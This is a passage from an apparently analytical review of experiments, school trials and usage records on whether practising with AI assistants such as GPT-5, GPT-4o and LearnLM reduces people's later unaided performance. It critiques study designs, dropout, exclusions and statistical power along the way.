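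Suppose that differences of up to 5 points don't matter, individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and both groups average exactly 70%. With 100 people in each group, the 90% interval for the difference between them runs from about −3.5 to +3.5, so the groups are equivalent by this standard. With 25 in each group, the observed difference is still zero, but the interval runs from about −7 to +7, which is too wide to rule out a benefit or a harm of 6 points.

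Choosing the equivalence bounds requires judgment, since a 5-point difference may be trivial in a quiz and serious in a hospital. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting them in advance, based on the smallest effect worth having. Otherwise, researchers could widen the bounds until the result falls within them.

Trattner's study of health claims shows how a result can remain unresolved. In the delayed test, the odds of a correct judgment in the evidence-first group were 0.79 times those in the answer-first group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to just over 1. The difference was not quite significant, but a test for equivalence within 5 points was also inconclusive. Similarly, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who had used AI later held 0.25 more discs per game without it. The interval, from −0.58 to 1.09,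 is compatible with a small harm or a larger benefit.

### People who don't come back

Some participants don't return for a delayed test, and they may differ from those who do. In an invented example, half of each group would score 80% on the delayed test and the other half would score 60%. Both groups would average 70%, so the type of practice made no difference. If half of the lower scorers in the AI group don't return, the rest of that group averages 73%, and AI practice appears to help.

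Similar return rates don't remove the problem. If half of the stronger people in the comparison group also stay away, those who return average 67%. The return rate is then 75% in both groups, but AI practice still appears to raise scores by almost 7 points.

In Trattner's study, 474 of the 552 participants took the delayed test, so the comparison covers about 86% of those assigned. He recommends estimating the effect for everyone assigned, including those who dropped out, and reporting how the conclusion would change under different assumptions about the missing scores. Excluding people after assignment because they answered too quickly or failed an attention check can cause the same bias as dropout.

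Reducing dropout is better still. Contractor and Reyes paid students 5 dollars for attending only the first session and 50 dollars for attending both, and 97.2% returned for the second. With so few missing, dropout could hardly have produced their result.

### Lower scores and lost skill

If two groups both score 60% at the start, and then one scores 65% after AI practice and the other 70% after active practice, both have improved. The AI group improved less, but its lower score doesn't show that AI damaged its skills. Scoring lower than a group that didn't practise at all would be stronger evidence of harm. But the group that didn't practise may have learned something from the tests themselves, so the AI group could score lower without having got worse.

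To show that people have lost skill, researchers need to test the same people before and after, on questions of comparable difficulty. If the later claims are harder, scores will fall even if nobody has forgotten anything. Trattner suggests varying the order of the sets of claims between participants, so that no set appears only at the start or only at the end.

A drop over time isn't sufficient evidence without a comparison group. Trattner cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is concerning, but other things may have changed over the same period, such as the patients or the doctors' workload.

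### What the framework leaves out

Every claim in Trattner's experiment needs a documented reference judgment based on good evidence. This allows for some uncertainty, because the right judgment can be that the evidence is insufficient. The requirement excludes questions on which well-informed people disagree even when they accept the same facts, such as whether a city should ban single-use plastics. Someone could learn to reason much better about the ban by considering objections or noticing a hidden assumption, but there is no agreed answer for them to move towards.

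The formulas would work with any score, but we still lack a good measure of reasoning. Contractor and Reyes come closer to one by having students write a second essay a week later without AI. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in rated the essays on criteria such as accuracy and use of evidence. But they also rated organisation and style, and a student can write more smoothly without reasoning any better. The graders all had advanced degrees, though not necessarily in the subject of the essay.

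Accuracy can mislead even when there is a right answer, because a participant who withholds judgment on everything will be right about every claim that lacks sufficient evidence. Trattner proposes recording what people search for and which sources they open in addition to accuracy, although opening a source doesn't prove that someone understood it.

The preprint's "flip task" is a more revealing question format. The user has to say which change in how researchers obtained the evidence would alter the right response to a claim. For the sports drink, the answer is to run the trial in adults who don't exercise regularly. Making the trial two weeks longer, or testing performance by cycling instead of running, would make no difference. Someone who has only memorised that the evidence is insufficient could only guess. In the preprint, flip tasks are part of practice, but they could also be used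 as a delayed test, with new claims and no AI.

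## Laboratory experiments that take the model away

Most laboratory experiments that test people without the model take place in one sitting, so people are tested within minutes of practicing, whereas Trattner recommends waiting a week or more. The experiments usually compare working with a model to doing the same work without AI. Some found that people did worse after using a model, while others found no clear difference or a small benefit.

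### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Each compared using OpenAI's GPT-5 with using no AI.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which began with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and built up to expressions with several operations. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score.

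On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them (20%, compared with 11%). Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that a participant had given up.

These figures are unreliable because of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would usually fail the second requirement when working alone, but could pass it by copying from GPT-5. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 AI users, so the control group lost many of its weakest members while the AI group kept most of theirs. In the worst case, if none of the excluded people could have solved a single test problem, the gap would disappear, and the averages for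 everyone assigned would have been about 54% in the control group and 55% in the AI group.

Liu and colleagues point out this problem and designed the second experiment to avoid it. All 667 participants first tried three easy problems without help. The researchers dropped those who solved none or failed the attention check, which removed 41 people from each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing worked solutions to the easy problems, then removed it before the test so that both groups lost something from the screen.

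This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The effect size was −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, but this difference was not significant. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group again did worse, with 78% against 85%.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Each question presented two short texts with conflicting views, for instance on whether video game tournaments are a sport, and asked how the author of one would respond to the other. Of 201 participants, 168 passed the attention check and a pretest question. The AI group answered five practice questions with GPT-5, and the control group answered them without it. Both groups then answered three more questions alone. The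 AI group got 76% of these right and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%, with any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. The exclusions were again slightly uneven between the groups, but the gap in correct answers was still 11 points after the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group.

The second and third experiments are fairly good evidence that people did worse just after using GPT-5 than after practising alone, but it is less clear why. Skipped fraction problems counted as wrong, so the three-point difference in skipping could account for up to half of the six-point gap in the second experiment. Someone who has just lost a convenient tool, and earns nothing extra for a right answer, may not bother with a problem they could solve.

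Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who rely on AI don't find out what they can do themselves. They didn't test either idea. A simpler explanation is that the control group had just practised on 11 problems, while many AI users had copied the answers.

The test also closely resembled the practice. One of its three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice in both fraction experiments, so some people may have remembered that the answer was 11/20.

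### Learning something new

Most adults have studied fractions before, so the experiments with GPT-5 largely tested a skill that participants already had. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied software developers learning something unfamiliar. They had to use Trio, a library for the programming language Python that helps a program handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio.

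Everyone received starter code and a short explanation of the necessary concepts, and had 35 minutes to build two features. The experiment compared people who wrote the code by hand with people who also had an AI assistant, which could see their code and produce a correct solution on request. Participants knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers also encouraged them to work quickly.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, an effect size of 0.74. If the groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the effect could be small or very large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. Scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic suggests that people who coded by hand ran into more errors and learned from fixing them.

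The experiment compared people who used one assistant with people who used none, and tested them within minutes. It is better evidence that people failed to learn than that they lost skill, because nobody knew Trio at the start.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles, which most participants could improve at within an hour. Each puzzle gave five clues that fixed the order of six objects. The 124 participants solved some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes with or without help, then solved more alone. The "AI" was a button that always revealed the correct position of one object. It was not a language model, so the study provides no evidence about how models explain things.

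People earned one point for each puzzle they solved. One group lost 0.1 points for each request for help, another lost 0.18, and a third had no help. Wu and colleagues measured progress by the number of objects people placed correctly per minute. From the first phase to the last, this rate rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group that lost 0.18 points per request and 1.32 in the group that lost 0.1.

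The order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues report that the difference between cheap help and no help was significant at the 10% level in a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. All three groups were about equally accurate in the last phase. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had received none took 92.

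Wu and colleagues also tried to predict how people would do alone from how they had done in the middle phase. Their formula overestimated the later performance of people who had asked for help and underestimated that of people who hadn't. A teacher or manager who sees only assisted work could make the same mistake.

### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer.

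Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the drop came from fabricated items, which people increasingly mistook for real ones.

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may damage people's ability to detect false news in the long term. The experiment can't support this because everyone used the chatbot, so boredom or tiredness may have caused the drop instead. The researchers themselves mention tiredness, and the unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session.

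The judgments that people made at the start of each session are more informative about lasting skill. By week 4, two weeks after their last conversation with GPT-4o, people's accuracy on these judgments was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study (confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7), so there was no sign of improvement and no clear sign of harm. This result covers only 67 of the 105 people who started, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks.

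GPT-4o was also used to correct people's beliefs about particular stories rather than to teach them how to check a story. A chatbot instructed to teach might have done better, but Rani and colleagues tested only one model in one role.

### Experiments without a clear penalty

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a task that resembled office work. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. They read a report with text, a figure and a table, then wrote back with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. Some had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report, and the others worked alone. Participants could earn up to about 18 dollars for good answers.

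The assistant raised email scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with no higher education or less than half of a degree, and by 0.83 among people with more education. The more educated group led by 0.55 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.14 with it.

Everyone then answered questions without the assistant. The boss, who hadn't read the email yet, asked what was causing the problem. Two multiple-choice questions tested whether people had understood the figure and remembered a fact. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had worked alone. Among more educated people, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations and not significant.

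The benefit may not depend on education, since chance could easily have produced the gap between these two effects. The benefit came from the question about the cause, and prior access to AI made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Neither group showed any sign of harm, even though 64% of the people who used the assistant had pasted its text straight into their email.

This result is more credible because completion rates were similar with and without AI, at 64% and 66% of those who qualified, and because Cruces and colleagues checked for cheating. They estimate that about 13% of the control group used outside AI. This would tend to make the groups look more alike, so it could have hidden part of a benefit or penalty, but it is unlikely to have turned a penalty into a benefit.

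Experiments with fractions don't always find a clear penalty either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues report an experiment with 704 people in Britain, with predictions and analysis registered in advance. Participants read a short review of the rules, practised on ten problems and took a test of six new ones. The assistant used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. By default it explained how to approach a problem, and it gave the full answer only when explicitly asked.

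Maier and colleagues had predicted that people who practised with the assistant would do worse on the test than people who practised without AI. The assistant group averaged 62% and the group without AI averaged 65%, but the difference was not significant.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Assistant | Comparison group | Unaided test | Result after using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-5 | Same fraction problems alone | Three problems, one of them repeated | 6 points lower |
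| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | GPT-5 | Same reading questions alone | Three new questions | 13 points lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | One coding assistant | Same programming task by hand | Quiz on the library they had just used | 17 points lower |
| Wu and colleagues | Button that reveals part of the solution | Similar puzzles alone | More puzzles | Similar accuracy, but slower after cheap help |
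| Rani and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | New headlines | 15 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Same business task alone | Questions about that task | Slightly higher for the less educated, no clear difference for the rest |
| Maier and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Similar fraction practice alone | Six new problems | 3 points lower, not significant |

The two sets of fraction experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The averages and standard deviations that Maier and colleagues report give a 95% interval of about −11 to +5 points for their three-point difference. The six-point penalty from the second GPT-5 experiment is well inside that interval, so their study doesn't rule out a penalty of that size.

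There may also be a real difference between the two. Maier and colleagues think their assistant did less harm because people had to ask for a full answer. Fewer than 40% of the people given the assistant with no other intervention ever did, while 61% of the AI users in the second GPT-5 experiment said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. The British participants also knew from the start that they would be tested without AI, which may have encouraged them to practise.

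The business experiment differs more fundamentally, because it tested people on the problem they had just worked on. Someone who had read GPT-4.1's diagnosis could repeat it to the boss a minute later, while someone who had worked alone and reached the wrong diagnosis would probably repeat that. Cruces and colleagues call the benefit "carry-over" rather than learning because they didn't ask people to solve a second business problem alone. If they had, people who had pasted the first answer might have done no better than the control group, or worse.

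The Trio quiz also covered material from the task, and the AI group did worse on it. The results may differ because a person can remember the cause of a cafeteria's problems after reading it once, but finding an error in unfamiliar code takes an understanding that people don't get from copying code.

The comparison groups also had different opportunities to learn. People who did fractions alone had ten or more similar problems and could see the correct solution after a mistake, so anyone who copied the answers instead missed a lot of good practice. The Argentine control group attempted one difficult task and went straight to the questions, so there was much less practice for a model to displace.

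Payment could matter too. Cruces and colleagues and Wu and colleagues paid people for correct answers after the help was removed, while Liu and colleagues didn't. In the puzzle study, people who had received cheap help were slower but no less accurate, as we might expect if they kept working on puzzles they found hard because they were being paid. But payment can't be the whole explanation, because Maier and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers either and found no clear harm.

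### Answers and hints

Several of these studies suggest that the penalty depends on what people ask the assistant for. At the end of the second GPT-5 experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Use of GPT-5 | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped | Change in share solved since the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
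| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked GPT-5 for hints did about as well as the control group, and people who asked it for answers did much worse. But people chose how to use GPT-5, so the groups may have differed from the start, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that hints are harmless and answers are harmful.

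The people who were offered GPT-5 but never used it show how large such differences can be. They practised alone, as the control group did, yet solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems. Help from GPT-5 can't have caused that gap, which probably arose because people who turn down help tend to be more able or more motivated, though with only 37 people chance may have contributed. A difference of that size between people who ask for hints and people who ask for answers would be enough to explain the 11-point gap between those groups.

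The four groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems are a poor measure of how someone will cope with harder ones. Each pretest problem took one operation and two of the three test problems took more, so the 11-point fall in the last column of the table among people who asked for answers doesn't show that they lost any skill.

The programming experiment has a similar pattern in much smaller groups. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted AI users by how they had worked:

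| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

Only two people got the best score, and they might have done well however they used the assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts are a little more informative. They scored about as well as people who had no AI, and they fixed their own errors. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish that any of these habits caused the scores.

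Cruces and colleagues looked at effort instead of the type of request. Among people who had asked GPT-4.1 for help with much of the task, those who spent less time on it wrote emails as good as those who spent longer, but scored about 0.67 standard deviations lower on the questions afterwards. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of requests was unrelated to improvement once they controlled for that share. In both studies, conscientious people may have both worked longer and learned more.

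Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people an assistant that gives only answers or one that gives only hints, as some school trials have done. Maier and colleagues instead left the full range of help available and tried to influence what people asked for.

After each practice problem, some participants received a short feedback message written by the same model. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, then suggested something to notice about their understanding. It didn't tell them how much help to request. Others earned points, which had no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both feedback and points.

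| Condition | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that had feedback with the two that had the assistant but no feedback. Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a full answer to a given problem, and multiplied the odds of a correct test answer by 1.51. The simple average test scores were about 65.5% with feedback and 60% without it.

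These results are encouraging but not strong. Both were significant in the planned one-sided tests (p = 0.026 and 0.030), but neither would quite reach the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. The groups with feedback did about as well as people who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss without adding anything to ordinary practice.

Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting a habit. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer whether or not they got feedback. But after asking for one, people who got feedback asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who didn't.

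The reward made people use the assistant less overall, but it had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. Asking for guidance didn't lose points, but people on the reward scheme may have avoided the assistant altogether rather than work out which requests would. They also reported more mental effort than people who received feedback. The points were worth nothing, so money or grades might still work.

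Maier and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, so their experiment is better evidence than the comparisons between people who chose answers and people who chose hints. But it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for fewer answers, because the messages also told people to pay attention to their understanding. That could have improved their scores even if they had kept asking for the same help.

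### Which designs can rank models

A developer or a school can't use any of the experiments in the table to determine which model leaves people best able to work alone, because each experiment used only one assistant. The comparison was with no assistant, the same assistant under different conditions, or the same people at an earlier date. For example, the puzzle study compared two prices for the same button, and the feedback study compared four ways of presenting the same model.

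Comparing results between studies is not a reliable way to choose a model. People scored 6 points lower after using GPT-5 in one study and 3 points lower after using GPT-OSS-120B in another, but the two assistants also had different instructions, and the participants came from different countries and took different tests. GPT-5 might have lowered scores no more than GPT-OSS-120B did if its users had needed to ask explicitly for a full answer.

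To rank models, researchers have to randomly assign people to different models, keep the tasks and the later test the same, and remove the model before that test. The ranking doesn't require a group without AI, but researchers need one to find out whether even the best model is better than practising alone.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, came closer to such a design. They had 118 people discuss with a language model how to solve a problem, then carry out the solution on their own. People generally did better after working with models that had higher benchmark scores, but there were notable exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers would need to train for.

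As with the plans in Planorama, success here doesn't show that people learned anything they could apply to the next problem, so a ranking based on new problems might differ. The number of participants also limits how small a difference between models the study can detect.

KnowledgeGain applies a related idea to reading by testing what readers learn from generated science news. A test like this could rank models if researchers randomly assigned readers to articles by different models about the same findings. They would also need to test readers beforehand, or include a group that hadn't read the articles, to separate what people learned from what they already knew.

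The main obstacle to ranking models is the number of people required. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two models, at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

n = 16(σ/δ)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. In the second GPT-5 experiment, σ was about 34 percentage points. Detecting a six-point difference would take about 510 people per model, and a three-point difference more than 2,000. Two good models would probably differ from each other by less than either differs from no model at all, so the larger figure may be the more realistic one.

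A longer test would reduce the number of participants needed, because scores on three problems depend heavily on luck. Researchers could also use pretest scores to account for differences in ability. Having each person use several models would reduce the number even further, but only if the skills they practiced with each were unrelated. Someone who learned to add fractions with one model would bring that knowledge to the next.

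Even a well-designed ranking would apply only to the models as the researchers set them up. A model told to give hints may leave people better prepared than a stronger one that answers immediately, but the order could reverse if both had the same instructions. A school choosing between finished products would want to test them with the instructions they come with, while a developer choosing a model for a new tutor would want to give every model the same instructions.

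## Trials and usage records in schools

Most of the laboratory experiments lasted a single session, and little depended on the results. In contrast, students may use a chatbot for years, and their exam scores can decide which school or university they attend. Some researchers study students by running trials in which they decide who gets which tool. Others analyse the records that schools and learning platforms already keep. These records cover far more students, but the researchers didn't control who used AI, so they have to infer its effect on scores.

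### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkey

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty ordinary classes from grades 9 to 11. It consisted of four 90-minute sessions, in which students practised and then took an exam without AI.

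One group practised without AI. A second used GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time and would solve a problem on request. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions meant to protect learning. It gave hints but didn't directly reveal the answer.

| Group | Practice, compared with no AI | Exam, compared with no AI | If the group without AI had averaged 40 points on both |
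|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | 59 in practice, 33 in the exam |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | 91 in practice, about 40 in the exam |

(The last column is an invented illustration. The percentages are relative, so a 17% fall is not 17 points.)

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Because the researchers decided which chatbot each student got, the trial is better evidence about answers and hints than the previous section's comparisons between people who chose answers and people who chose hints.

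GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Tutor users had solved more than twice as many practice problems, so most of that improvement must have come from the hints rather than from skills they retained without them. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would greatly overestimate how much students had learned.

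How good this result is depends on what the tutor would replace. If students already do their homework with an ordinary chatbot, switching them to GPT Tutor could spare them a 17% loss. If they practise without AI, which is close to what Trattner calls active practice, the exam results give the school no reason to buy it. The tutor might still save teachers time or make practice less discouraging.

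Students who used AI, even high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Bastani works, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the harm.

### Trials with better results

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems together instead of mainly listening, in a physics course at Harvard. The students with the tutor learned more in less time and reported more engagement and motivation, according to a summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. The class was a demanding comparison because teachers had refined it over many years. Miller called it "very, very well taught" in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course engagement doubled* (2024).

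The two groups differed in more than whether they had AI. The tutor was designed around teaching principles and tailored to the course, and its users could work at their own pace, while a class has to keep roughly together. A carefully written workbook might have given students some of the same advantages. To find out how much the language model contributed, researchers would need a third group of students who studied the same material alone, at their own pace, without a chatbot.

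The tutoring also served a different purpose than in the Turkish trial. Kestin and colleagues recommend AI tutoring as a first substantial introduction to difficult material. In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor helped students practise, and the classmates they were compared with were practising too. A tutor can probably improve more easily on a lesson that moves at the wrong speed than on solving problems, which is already an effective way to learn.

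Google tested its own tutoring model in British schools. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, report a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. For about an hour a week, their classes used Eedi, a website on which students work through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the site stepped in with one of three kinds of help:

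- Ninety-one students always got a pre-written hint that addressed their particular mistake.
- The other 74 students got a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the site decided at random whether a human tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching.

LearnLM was instructed to ask guiding questions without giving the answer. It also received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. A qualified teacher read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it.

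| Share of students who then succeeded | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most informative because it covers a new topic that students attempted before getting any help. Students with LearnLM did 10 points better than those who got hints. Students with a human tutor and no AI did 4.5 points better than the hint group, so only the remaining 5.5 points could come from LearnLM. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The trial's estimated probability that LearnLM was better than the human tutor is 93.6%, which is promising for an exploratory trial but leaves a real chance that LearnLM added nothing.

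The trial tested LearnLM under human supervision. The supervisors approved 76.4% of its messages with at most a tiny change, such as deleting an emoji, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had lost patience. One tutor recalled students who became so frustrated that they gave up on the question. Without a supervisor to cut the questions short, more students might have given up, and LearnLM might have helped them less.

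The same student could get a human tutor on one unit and LearnLM on the next. This allows a precise comparison between single sessions, but the trial can't show what months with LearnLM would do. Some tutors also said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these when they worked alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's benefit.

Newer course studies include *AI-assisted learning in exercise physiology*, in which students who used a specially built chatbot improved by 3.38 points and a comparison group by 1.97, an effect size of 0.80. The researchers didn't assign students at random, so they caution that the chatbot may not have caused the difference. Contractor and Reyes did randomise and found a benefit, but a week later it had shrunk by almost half.

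Results from developers' studies also differ. Google's trial of LearnLM suggests a benefit, while Anthropic's 2026 experiment with programmers found a loss. The difference may have more to do with the assistants' instructions than with the models, since LearnLM was told to withhold the answer and Anthropic's assistant would write the whole program.

### Thirty months of exams in a Chinese county

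In all these trials, researchers chose the tool. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied students who chose for themselves. Their data cover 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of all secondary students in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied scores from monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, and the time between opening each assignment and handing it in. In a June 2025 survey, students reported when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

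Strömberg and colleagues can't simply compare users with non-users, because the two groups might differ in other ways. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead. For students who started using AI in month g, the effect in a later month t is:

effect(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | started in g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | never started]

Here Y is a student's score, g − 1 is the last month before the student started, and E is the average over the students in each group. Suppose students who started in January averaged 100 in December and 82 in June, while those who never started went from 101 to 102. The estimated effect is −18 − 1, or −19 points. Any constant difference between the groups cancels out because it affects both months equally.

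The method assumes that the users' scores would have changed in the same way as the non-users' scores if the users had never started using AI, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, but before adoption the two groups' scores moved together and differed by only about 0.2%.

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their assignments took about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The drop was larger in mathematics (22%) than in English (17%) or Chinese (9%), and larger for students with high initial scores. Exam scores fell by about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and by about 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

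Matching trends before adoption don't rule out another change in a student's life at the time of adoption. A boy who loses interest in school in January may start copying his homework from a chatbot and stop studying for exams. His scores would fall even if the chatbot had no effect on his learning. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fall this far without AI. Only five students did as badly over six months without using it, even though nearly everyone was a non-user in 2022 and 2023. This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to lost interest in school, though smaller losses of motivation could still account for part of it.

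The size of the effect is itself a reason for caution. In mathematics it is 0.84 standard deviations, about four times the effect in the second GPT-5 experiment, yet the homework time that students saved was only 5% or 6% of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practice problems are an especially productive use of time, and that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other work too. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure whether students outsourced other work.

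Non-users generally spent at least 50 minutes on each homework assignment. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% spent less than that, earned high homework scores and did badly in exams. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes got about the same exam scores as non-users who took as long. These users had scored about average before using AI, so they don't seem to have been stronger students already, but they may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn from a chatbot. Making other users spend 50 minutes on an assignment might therefore not have the same result.

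The most alarming falls were in the entrance exams for high school (24%) and university (18%). These figures apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, when few students in the county did. The average fall across all users was about 7%. The evidence is also weaker than for the monthly exams because students sit each entrance exam only once, so there is no earlier trend in the same exam to check.

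### Word problems and graphs

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, didn't know which students used AI, so they compared types of problem, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graphing tasks are much harder to hand to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen. If students use AI to get through their work, they should speed up on word problems but not on graphs.

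The researchers analysed 3.2 million records of students learning a topic between 2015 and 2025. They fitted this formula to the average time that each topic took in each quarter of a year:

log(time) = topic + quarter + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT)

The topic term accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter term accounts for anything that speeds up or slows down every topic at once. "Word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graphs, so β measures how much the time spent on word problems changed relative to graphs with each quarter after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. For college students, β was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time per quarter, which compounds to a fall of 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. There was no detectable change in grade 5, where children presumably have less freedom to use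 chatbots.

This design also assumes parallel trends, but between problems instead of students. It assumes that without AI, the time spent on word problems and graphs would have changed at the same rate. Students losing interest in mathematics would bias this comparison less than the one in the Chinese study, because they would probably rush through both types of problem. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students were taking slightly longer on word problems relative to graphs, so the later fall doesn't continue an earlier trend.

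Rismanchian and colleagues checked their explanation with ALEKS's placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student may take. Some students take it under supervision at a testing centre, and others take it unsupervised. The time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems on unsupervised tests, but it didn't fall on supervised ones. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

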